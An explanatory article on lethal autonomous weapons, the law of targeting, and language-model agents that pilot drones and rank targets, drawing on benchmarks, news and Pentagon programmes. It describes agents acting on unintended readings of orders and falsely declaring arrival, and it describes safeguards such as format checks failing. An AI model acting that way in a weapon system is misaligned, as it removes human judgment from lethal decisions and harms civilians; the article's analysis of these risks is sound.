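# Lethal autonomous weapons and drone control by language-model agents

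## Autonomous weapons, the law of targeting and language-model agents

A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow jobs such as destroying radar transmitters or shooting down incoming missiles. The war in Ukraine has widened interest in them because a drone that needs no radio link can keep working when radio signals are jammed. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explained that both armies there jam signals so heavily that many remotely piloted drones fail before they arrive.

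Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are new to this field. Software companies and armed forces are now trying them as agents, which are programs that work through a task step by step. The agents are meant to interpret a commander's order, direct drones, or find and rank possible targets. Whether such an agent is part of an autonomous weapon, or only headquarters software used at an earlier stage, depends on definitions that officials wrote with missiles and drones in mind.

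### Who selects the target

The most widely borrowed definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the US forces. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. The definition does not mention AI or flight. It covers a ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself, but not an uncrewed aircraft whose pilot controls its flight and weapons from a distant base.

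The department counts operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon. The operator can watch and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the weapon can attack without the operator's approval. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

The department's examples of a "specific target group" are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The formation the operator selected no longer exists, and the 2023 text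 does not make clear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one at a time. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that text.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition. Its June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, describes autonomous weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", and whose users will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. This definition focuses more on what the user can know, while the US wording is about what the operator still has to do. Read literally, the ICRC definition also covers landmines, which the US directive expressly excludes.

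Much of the public debate uses a third vocabulary. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each attack, "on the loop" when a person watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when neither is true. Just Security roughly matches the first to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones, which leaves the third for autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. The match is inexact. For example, a fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous because an operator chose its target, even if nobody can recall it after launch. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that the three terms are not agreed legal categories.

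### The targeting cycle

Selecting and engaging a target are parts of a longer process that soldiers often call the kill chain. US doctrine for targets that appear at short notice divides this process into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. One example of such a target is a truck-mounted rocket launcher somewhere behind the front.

To *find* the launcher, someone has to notice it, perhaps in hours of drone video. Recognition software can already scan more footage than any team of analysts, but it then also determines which footage no analyst sees. To *fix* the launcher is to establish what it is and exactly where it is. Software can compare the image with stored examples and calculate coordinates. To *track* the launcher is to follow it as it drives off, which machines do much better than people.

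The fourth step, *target*, includes the decision whether to strike. A staff proposes the launcher as a target (target nomination), ranks it against other candidates, picks a weapon, and checks the law and the orders in force. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. A machine can propose and rank targets while leaving the approval to a person. If the machine's output replaces the approval as well, the weapon is autonomous. *Engaging* the launcher means firing and guiding the weapon, often with software steering it over the last stretch. *Assessing* means looking at the wreck and deciding whether to strike again.

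The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do most of the targeting work. It may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator controls which targets are selected. A weapon can therefore still be classed as semi-autonomous when the operator only accepts a target that software found, identified and ranked first.

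### What the law requires of an attack

That remaining human decision carries legal duties. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, contains three rules about attacks. Their best-known written form is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

*Distinction* requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objects, not at civilians or at fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. An attacker may target a rocket launcher, for example, but not a civilian lorry of the same size and shape parked beside it.

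Under *proportionality*, an attacker must not strike a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Striking the launcher on an empty hillside raises no difficulty, but if its crew parks it against a full apartment block, a commander has to weigh the value of destroying it against the number of people likely to die in the building, and may have to call off the strike.

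*Precautions in attack* are the practical steps that put the other two rules into effect. The attacker must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the facts change. If a school bus stops next to the launcher while the operator can still divert the missile, the operator must do so.

The protocol places the duty of precaution on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Gerald Mako takes this to mean that the law requires human judgment on all three rules. He warns that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video for checking that judgment later. Lawyers and governments disagree largely about when the judgment has to happen. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon can still exercise judgment, but in advance,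 about targets they have not seen. That may be enough for a weapon that attacks only air-defence radars over open sea, but it is very hard to see how it could be enough for one that attacks any truck it finds in a populated district, because civilians may arrive near the truck after the launch. The ICRC therefore wants to prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest by target type, area, duration and scale.

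### What a weapon can do and what its users let it do

A weapon's specifications are rarely enough to determine which category it belongs to. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters on its own since the early 1990s, and Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

The Altius drones made by the American firm Anduril are the clearest example of the gap between what a weapon can do and how it is used. They can recognise and track targets, coordinate with one another and carry out a whole mission, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target. If he was right, users operate an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, and they could reverse that overnight by changing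 their procedure.

In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The operation therefore fits the semi-autonomous definition, but it is close to the boundary with autonomous weapons. The quadcopters also carried software that could correct their course after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact, and this software controlled much of what happened after the signal dropped.

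Outsiders disagree about what the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, did in Libya's civil war. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use there against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had operated fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. The Ukrainian outlet Glavcom noted in 2026 that nobody had confirmed a death from autonomous use in that episode.

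Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target to crash into. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and Just Security writes that it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. That assessment comes from Russia's enemy, though Ukrainian officers have had captured hardware to examine. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a teardown found an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside, a small computer whose cheapest versions cost $249.

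### Reports of killing without a human decision

The same model of computer provided the best evidence so far of a lethal attack of this kind. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student, as Kramer (2026) reported for the New York Times. Russian operators had sent it to the area without designating a target. Investigators found no antenna for contacting an operator. The computer was unencrypted, so they could read the list of object types its makers had trained it to attack. The likely target was the station's propane tanks. The investigators were Ukrainian, but they had code and wreckage, and nobody has produced as much evidence for Libya.

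The claim that Ukraine was the first to kill with autonomous drones is weaker. In June 2026 *New Scientist* published remarks by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He described a one-off test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary of the interview, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode and searched an assigned stretch of the front for anything their software recognised. The operators had no video and could not stop them. Piloted drones went in afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", in Kokhanovskyy's words (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026).

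No footage of the attack exists, so the deaths are inferred from what the later drones showed. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that soldiers have died this way, and notes that Ukrainian rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter, since he says the government is discussing with defence companies whether to relax those rules. Another source for the claim that Ukraine has experimented with full autonomy is Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, who told the New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

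Kokhanovskyy said the ministry's ban had prevented wide use of such drones. In November 2026, after treaty talks in Geneva ended without a commitment to binding rules, an Associated Press report on WFTV cited activists who said the drones had been used in select instances but not rolled out widely. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, reports more activity in UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. He describes dozens of Molniya drones every day around Zaporizhzhia that can navigate by landmarks and identify targets on their own, but his figure counts drones detected, not attacks in which a drone selected its own target. Poor reliability also limits their use. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), the analyst Rob Lee said in December that automatic target recognition still makes a significant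 number of errors.

Both armies routinely use "last-mile autonomy", in which an operator picks the target and software flies the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. From the ground, such a drone can look identical to one that selects its own targets, because both can have the same airframe, camera and computer.

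### From image classifiers to language-model agents

The software in these drones is much narrower than the AI that most people now use at work. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis, a drone from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. A pilot steered it towards an old car on a dirt road, selected the car, and saw a red flash that confirmed the lock. He then let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the firm, told NPR that this technology was very different from the AI in the data centres that power Claude, and compared his drones to calculators.

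A drone of this type runs two main programs, an image classifier and guidance software. The classifier is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it on a large set of labelled pictures, tuning the numbers until it labels the pictures correctly. In flight, the network marks objects in each video frame and gives each one a label from a fixed list, with a score for how well the label fits. Ordinary code then checks the score against a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the system miss fewer tanks but mistake more tractors for tanks. The guidance software keeps the marked object in view and steers the drone towards it. Neither program represents surrender, or the presence of many civilians, unless someone has built that in.

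A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train it first on an enormous body of writing and then on examples and ratings that teach it to follow instructions. Its input and output can be almost anything a person can write. It usually picks among the probable words with some randomness, so the same order can produce different plans on different runs. The ICRC refers to this randomness when it warns that "non-deterministic AI" makes weapons exponentially less predictable, although its paper offers no measurement to support "exponentially".

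A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "follow the white van", and outputs movements or control commands for a machine. A classifier could do something similar only if its makers had already included white vans in its list of categories.

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. Given the order "watch the bridge until dusk and report every vehicle", it writes a plan, calls a tool (say, a program that sends a drone to given coordinates), reads the result, revises the plan and continues until it judges the goal met. This appeals to a commander with forty drones and three operators because nobody has to program the individual steps, but it also means that nobody has seen those steps before the agent takes them.

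Language-model agents raise the question of alignment, the extent to which an AI system does what its principals intend, within the limits that they and the law set. A classifier usually fails by mislabeling something, but an agent can label everything correctly and still act on an interpretation of the order that its commander never intended. In the earlier example of the scattered tanks, an agent ordered to destroy the formation might treat each straggler as covered by that order, or might ask first, and better image recognition would not determine which it does.

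The Pentagon's existing categories fit language-model agents poorly. Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems "plan, test, and execute" actions of several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds it unclear where this falls in the Pentagon's scheme. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, so an agent that gives an officer a list of targets to approve would leave the drones semi-autonomous. If the same agent had authority to assign targets to the drones under a general order, the agent and drones together could select and engage targets without an operator, even if the drones' code had not changed.

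## How a language-model agent controls drones

If an officer types "find the white van near the bridge and keep it in view", several programs have to process that order before the drone's rotors change speed. Most of these programs are older than language models, and some can reject or change the model's requests. How much of the flight the model controls depends on how the system's builders divided the work between it and the other programs.

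### From a sentence to a motor

The model receives the order, its developers' standing instructions, a description of the tools it may call and, in many systems, an image from the drone's camera. It then writes a plan, such as flying to the bridge, turning until a van appears and moving closer. The ethicist Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, points out that the agent also decides when it has enough information and when to consult a person. The model is therefore the first point at which an order can be stopped, but only if its training and instructions lead it to consult someone.

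A language model controls a drone by writing text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives details such as coordinates and a height. Ordinary software turns this text into a command, so the model has no direct connection to the motors. Until recently, engineers wrote new software for almost every pairing of model and drone. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) presents a general version called DroneServer. It connects the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for describing tools to a language model, with MAVLink, the open message format that most open-source drones use. Eleven models from four providers flew simulated missions through the same server, and eight completed at least 90% of the benchmark's six flying missions.

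Ramos Silva and Burke treat the model as an "untrusted commander". Their server checks each command before it reaches the aircraft, requires confirmation for dangerous ones and keeps a log. It also enforces a geofence, a boundary on the map, independently of the model. No aircraft left the permitted zone in 110 simulated trials of the geofence. Checking only a command's format gives much less protection. Ramos Silva and Burke cite a test on small electronic devices in which the Model Context Protocol's format check blocked none of 138 attempts to use functions that were not permitted.

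A geofence uses only the drone's coordinates, so it can keep the drone out of the next village but cannot verify that a van inside the boundary is the right one. That would require a separate check that recognises vans at least as reliably as the model does.

The autopilot sits below the server and is the firmware that keeps the drone level and carries out commands. A quadcopter tips over without constant correction, so the autopilot measures its tilt and adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second. It can also prevent the motors from starting after a failed sensor check or, if the owner has set it to, fly the drone home when the battery runs low. Language models take from about half a second to several seconds to answer, which is far too slow for balancing a drone. They would also add little, since engineers solved balancing long ago with a modest amount of mathematics.

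After each movement, the drone sends a new picture, which the software adds to the model's next request, usually with a short list of recent actions.

### Ten models as pilots

*Taking Flight with Dialogue* (Lim, Khor and colleagues, 2025), an early test of this loop, paired small language models with vision models that answered yes or no when asked whether an object was in view. The language model could turn the drone or move it up to three metres, and the open-source autopilot PX4 did the flying. Three of the four language models produced valid commands every time, but even the best pairing reached the target in only 8 of its 20 simulated missions. The drone often stopped short of the half-metre circle around the target or overshot it, and the vision models sometimes detected objects that were not there. In the real flights, a human operator stood ready to make the drone hover and take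 over the controls.

Those models had between 3 and 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Newer and larger models do better. In September 2026, a team at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud published the broadest comparison so far, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The team tested ten models that accept both pictures and text. In their benchmark, DroneCATS, the model makes every decision about where to fly, with no separate planner to correct it.

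At each step the model receives one camera picture and picks one of four actions. *Go* moves the drone towards a point in the picture, *rotate* turns it on the spot, *think* makes it hover while the model completes a short written checklist, and *finished* reports that the drone has arrived. For *go*, the model marks the point and estimates its distance. If it marks a point halfway between the centre and the right edge and estimates 10 metres, the controller calculates that the point is 10 metres ahead and 5 metres to the right. The controller then turns the drone and flies it at most 3 metres before the next picture. It relies on the model's distance estimate to shorten the steps near the target and then brake.

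The simulated tasks varied in whether the target was visible at the start and whether it moved. An instruction might be "go to the black SUV". Park and colleagues counted a flight as successful if the model declared arrival within 5 metres of the target (2.5 metres indoors) while the target was in the camera's view. Each model made 160 simulated flights with a single drone. The table gives success rates, except in the two columns on reaching the target and on time. "Real drone" refers to 20 indoor flights per model.

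| Model | One drone, simulated | Came within range of target | Seconds per answer | One real drone | Flying four drones itself | Commanding four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64% | 73% | 3.5 | 45% | 50% | 93% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 58% | 65% | 2.0 | – | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 71% | 1.4 | – | 13% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 2.9 | 30% | 47% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39% | 41% | 1.0 | – | 27% | 53% |
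| Qwen3.5-9B | 21% | 63% | 1.4 | 10% | 37% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6% | 19% | 1.0 | – | 17% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0% | 14% | 0.8 | – | 3% | 50% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0% | 26% | 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 31% | 33% | 0.6 | 55% | 3% | 3% |

The smaller models often flew to the right place but failed to declare arrival. Qwen3.5-9B came within range in 63% of its flights but succeeded in only 21%. In one flight, it was close enough from the seventh step but never declared arrival in 83 steps. Among the nine off-the-shelf models, the share of approaches that ended in a valid declaration correlated closely with scores on a separate test of how well they followed standing instructions. Nine models are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that these failures had more to do with following the rules in the prompt than with visual perception.

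The smallest model also improved mainly by learning when to declare arrival. Park and colleagues took Cosmos3-Edge-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on examples of the task. They made the examples from public photographs with known distances, none of them from the benchmark, and used simple rules to determine the correct action for each. Success in simulation rose from 0% to 31%, while the share of flights that came within range rose only from 26% to 33%.

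The benchmark's main score does not count false declarations of arrival. A model could declare arrival any number of times, and one valid declaration was enough. The fine-tuned model declared arrival about 12 times per flight and Qwen3.5-27B about 39 times. In one flight, the fine-tuned model declared arrival 16 metres from a target that its camera could not see. A delivery drone that made this error might leave a parcel in the wrong garden. If a declaration of arrival released a weapon, false declarations would matter more than the success rate.

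For the real flights, Park and colleagues used a DJI Tello, a light consumer quadcopter, in two rooms. The targets included an egg, a white umbrella, a toy plane and a person in a military uniform. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 11 of 20 flights and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9 of 20, so the order could easily change in a repeat. The difference is more convincing for moving targets, which travelled at 0.15 metres per second, roughly a tenth of walking speed. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 5 of 10 of those flights, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 together succeeded in 2 of 20.

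### One pilot for four drones, or a commander with four agents

A commander with forty drones wants each model to control more than one. Park and colleagues tried two ways of controlling four drones. In one, a single model received all four camera pictures and returned four actions at once. In the other, a commander model wrote a short order for each drone, such as "go to the sign at the far left and read it", and revised its orders every few steps. A separate agent flew each drone.

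The easiest task was to find a car with a given number plate. The next was to find the right sign at the end of one of four corridors. In the hardest task, the drones had to read numbers from three red signs, add them up and fly down the corridor marked with the sum.

All nine off-the-shelf models did better as commanders than as pilots of all four drones. One reason was that a large model needed about seven seconds to produce four actions, so the fleet moved about 8 times a minute, compared with 29 under a commander. Another was that smaller models mixed up the drones' pictures. In 75% of its *go* actions, Qwen3.5-27B sent all four drones towards the same point in their respective pictures, although each drone had a different view.

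The size of the gain is partly an artefact. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 flew the individual drones for every commander, so a weak model that moved from flying to commanding also got a much better pilot. The fairest comparison is Gemini Robotics-ER 2 commanding copies of itself, which raised its success rate from 53% to 77%. In a control run where each agent received the original instruction and there was no commander, the drones succeeded in 57% of the tasks. All five open models did worse than that as commanders.

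The hardest task required coordination. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each solved it in 8 out of 10 attempts, and no other commander solved it in more than 4. When Gemini 3.7 Flash could give each drone only one order, at take-off, it never solved the task. Without a map, average success on this task fell from 57% to 23% across the three commanders tested. With real drones, Park and colleagues could fly only two at a time because the Wi-Fi connections of a larger group interfered with one another. In these flights, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved the hardest task in 5 of 6 attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 3 and Qwen3.5-9B in 1.

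The fine-tuned model performed best in the real single-drone flights but succeeded only 3% of the time as a commander, because it had learned to fly towards things but not how to divide an order among other drones.

### Where control breaks

The first weak point is visual grounding, which means matching a description such as "white van" to the right part of the camera image. In one simulated flight, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 was approaching the wrong car when a *think* step led it to another one down the street. In another, Claude Opus 5 never found its target. These scenes were uncluttered, and nobody in them was trying to hide. A smoke-covered road with several white vans would be harder, and neither the geofence nor the autopilot would stop the drone from approaching the wrong one.

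More deliberation can correct such mistakes, but it takes time. When Park and colleagues removed the *think* action, average success on moving targets rose from 29% to 38%, though they also changed the prompt, which may explain part of the increase.

A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 45 metres during a three-second model call, so the answer refers to a picture taken 45 metres back. If a van is driving towards the drone at 10 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks by 75 metres in that time. If the drone was less than 45 metres from the object it was flying at when the picture was taken, the answer comes after the impact, too late to prevent the strike even if the model correctly recognised a school bus. The drone would cover 9 metres during a 0.6-second call, and 105 metres in the seven seconds needed for four joint actions.

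Park and colleagues also ran a smaller set of flights in a second simulator, which happened to run so slowly that the target moved for only about 0.4 simulated seconds during a four-second model call. This almost eliminated the effect of delay. Claude Opus 5 rose from fourth place to second, while the fast fine-tuned model fell to 18%. The two simulators also produced different images, so the change in delay may not explain the whole difference.

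A drone can cope with a model's slow answers by moving in short steps and waiting, as the benchmark's drones did, but an aircraft that must keep moving to stay in the air cannot do this. Alternatively, faster software can fly the drone towards the model's most recent goal while the model works on the next one. In Fly0, a research system that Park and colleagues describe, a model picks a destination about every two seconds and a conventional planner steers towards it, updating 50 times a second. The drone flies smoothly, but it may be heading towards a goal that the model is about to replace.

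Lost links cause a similar problem, because the largest models run in data centres and a drone that needs one for every decision stops getting decisions when somebody jams the signal. Ramos Silva and Burke dealt with part of this problem by storing the mission on their server instead of in the model's conversation. A 37.8-minute simulated mission continued while the program that had given the orders, a fixed script, was disconnected for 4 minutes. But when language models supervised the same mission, six of the nine scored trials failed.

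Designers choose what the aircraft does during such a gap. In Park and colleagues' four-drone tests, an order expired after six steps and the drone then held its position. Ramos Silva and Burke's aircraft flew on. Continuing makes sense for a farmland survey, but an armed drone that continued would go ahead with its attack after the last chance to recall it.

Running the model on the drone means it no longer depends on that link. Park and colleagues calculate that a 2-billion-parameter model fits into the memory of a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer from the same family as those investigators found in Russian drones. But they measured the model's speed on a much more powerful data-centre card, so it may take longer than 0.6 seconds on a drone.

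The last weak point is the context window, the limited amount of text and pictures that a model can consider at once. Adding context sometimes makes a model a worse pilot. When Park and colleagues added the views from the last five steps, average success on moving targets fell from 29% to 22% among models without special training, and most models became slower. The fine-tuned model, however, improved.

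Ramos Silva and Burke found that models that flew single-command missions well failed on longer ones because the starting point, the remaining legs and the condition for finishing existed only in the model's context. Their server also reported progress on a single leg in words that seemed to describe the whole mission, and the models acted on those reports. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute some of these failures to their server and conclude that the component that stores a mission's state should also report on it.

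### Scout AI's demonstration

None of these research drones carried a weapon, but Scout AI, an American company founded in 2024, has demonstrated a similar system with an armed drone. According to TechSpot, someone at a closed test in central California entered a command into the company's Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and passed parts of it to models of around 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones. An explosive drone then found and destroyed a truck.

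New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* described the same event from the company's video. According to Tampa Free Press' *One Voice, Many Machines*, Scout AI said that the footage contained no computer-generated images and that nobody had flown the machines by joystick. If the company's account is accurate, large and small models linked to real vehicles have completed an attack at least once.

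The film doesn't show how often the agents would succeed. A system that fails half the time has an even chance of succeeding on the first filmed attempt, and a company can choose which attempt to publish. It also chooses the site, the target and the weather. A strike on a truck at a test range cannot show whether the agents would have distinguished it from a similar civilian truck, or what they would have done if a person had walked up to it. In its press release, Scout AI claims that the software can "work in degraded comms", but only independent jamming tests could establish how well.

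The film also does not show whether the operator selected that particular truck or gave only an area and a type of vehicle, and the legal category depends on this.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator prize

The US military wants to buy software of this kind. On January 13, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for commercial technology, opened a competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offering up to $100 million in awards. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) calls for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by machines. Companies had until January 25 to apply. Competitors go through increasingly difficult rounds and are eliminated if they fail one.

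The announcement does not require a language model, but Davidovic considers language-model agents the obvious, and perhaps the only, way to direct many autonomous machines in plain language. Several of the companies behind the best-known models took an interest, though most of the public information about their involvement comes from unnamed people. OpenAI joined two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI also entered the contest, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026).

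Anthropic submitted a proposal to a Pentagon drone swarm contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon about limits on military use, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), which drew on records and unnamed sources, reports that Google advanced in the contest but withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review.

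Two of Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, with no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or deciding on targets. DroneDJ (2026) reported that several people familiar with the contest thought it critical to restrict generative AI to translation and to keep humans in the loop.

That restriction is less clear than it sounds, because a program translating "stop the column near the bridge" into instructions for drones has to decide which vehicles form the column and how close to the bridge they must be. Whatever the contract calls the model's role, the model has made part of the decision about targets unless the operator sees the result and confirms it before any drone moves.

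The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* described the contest as a six-month competition, but it was still running in November 2026, ten months after its launch. Evaluators were testing the entries live and judging whether they reduced the operator's workload and worked with different kinds of vehicle, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the department says it will publish the results when the competition ends.

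## How language models find and rank targets

Someone has to choose a target, such as a truck, before an orchestrator can send drones after it. In a large headquarters, staff do this with software that combines reports from many sensors and proposes targets in order of priority. Language models have recently become part of that software. The best-documented case is the US war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, although much of the public information about the model's role comes from unnamed sources.

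### From sensor feeds to a list

Armed forces collect far more pictures than their analysts can look at. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon's main tool for this problem is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

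Combining such sources is called data fusion. The software first gives every report a time and a position on a shared map. It then has to work out which reports describe the same thing, since a radar echo and a shape in a drone video that appear 50 metres apart could be one truck or two. Image-recognition models label possible targets and draw a yellow box around each on the user's screen, and a person is supposed to check the label.

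Users can then ask Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). An algorithm proposes aircraft or launchers for each target, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

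Much of automated targeting is older than language models. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that image recognition had helped find targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, calls this the first such public statement by the US military about individual strikes.

Language models let users question the system in ordinary language, and they can look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Measurements of the language models' contribution are lacking. For the system as a whole, an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

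### Four vehicles and "a small convoy"

Davidovic contrasts a fixed fusion pipeline with a language-model agent. In the pipeline, engineers decide in advance what counts as important, and every sensor must use the same coordinates and labels. If two sensors disagree, the pipeline probably displays the more confident reading, perhaps with a count of how many other sensors agree.

Good conventional software has weighed sensor readings by their known errors for decades, but it needs numbers or fixed categories. In Davidovic's example, a drone sees four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted message is a request for fuel for more than four trucks. Conventional software can use the drone's count, but it can't do much with the patrol's phrase unless someone has already decided how many vehicles make a small convoy.

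A language-model agent can read all three reports and consider what might explain the mismatch. Some of the trucks may be under trees, or the fuel may be for a second group that has not arrived. The agent can send another drone along the road, request a radar image or search older reports, and then revise its estimate. It can also take on a new goal during an operation, such as working out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage, without an engineer rewriting the software.

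The same flexibility makes the model's mistakes harder to predict. The three reports may be unrelated, and the four vehicles may belong to farmers. A model that is good at connecting fragments can connect these too, and a well-written explanation will not show the officer that the connection was a guess. The agent may also change how much evidence it requires. Davidovic describes one that records how tree shade altered the colour of an enemy vehicle and therefore accepts a less certain match the next time. That could be sensible, but it could also put a green civilian lorry on the target list.

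Davidovic's comparison is an argument about how such systems would work, and it includes no measurements of either kind. She found no public evidence that Lattice, the Anduril command system she uses as her main example, has a language model at its core. Companies are promoting the idea, however. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes agents that Scale AI is developing to send a better sensor whenever a weak one detects something unusual.

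### Why an accurate system can be wrong half the time

A second look is valuable because lawful targets are usually rare among the things a sensor detects. Suppose a district contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are lawful targets, and a system nominates 95% of the lawful targets and 1% of the other vehicles. It nominates 95 vehicles correctly and 99 of the other 9,900 wrongly, so about 49% of its 194 nominations are right.

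The share of nominations that are correct depends on the two error rates and on the base rate, the proportion of lawful targets among everything the system examines. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of lawful targets that the system finds and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, the share of correct nominations is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). An officer who hears that the system "finds 95% of targets" could easily assume that 95% of its nominations are targets, but that figure is *s*. The table applies the same system to three districts.

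| Lawful targets among 10,000 vehicles | Correct nominations | False nominations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |

A test on a range full of tanks would therefore make the system look much better than it would be in a town. Its performance also drops during a campaign, because the first strikes destroy the obvious targets and leave fewer of them for later searches to find.

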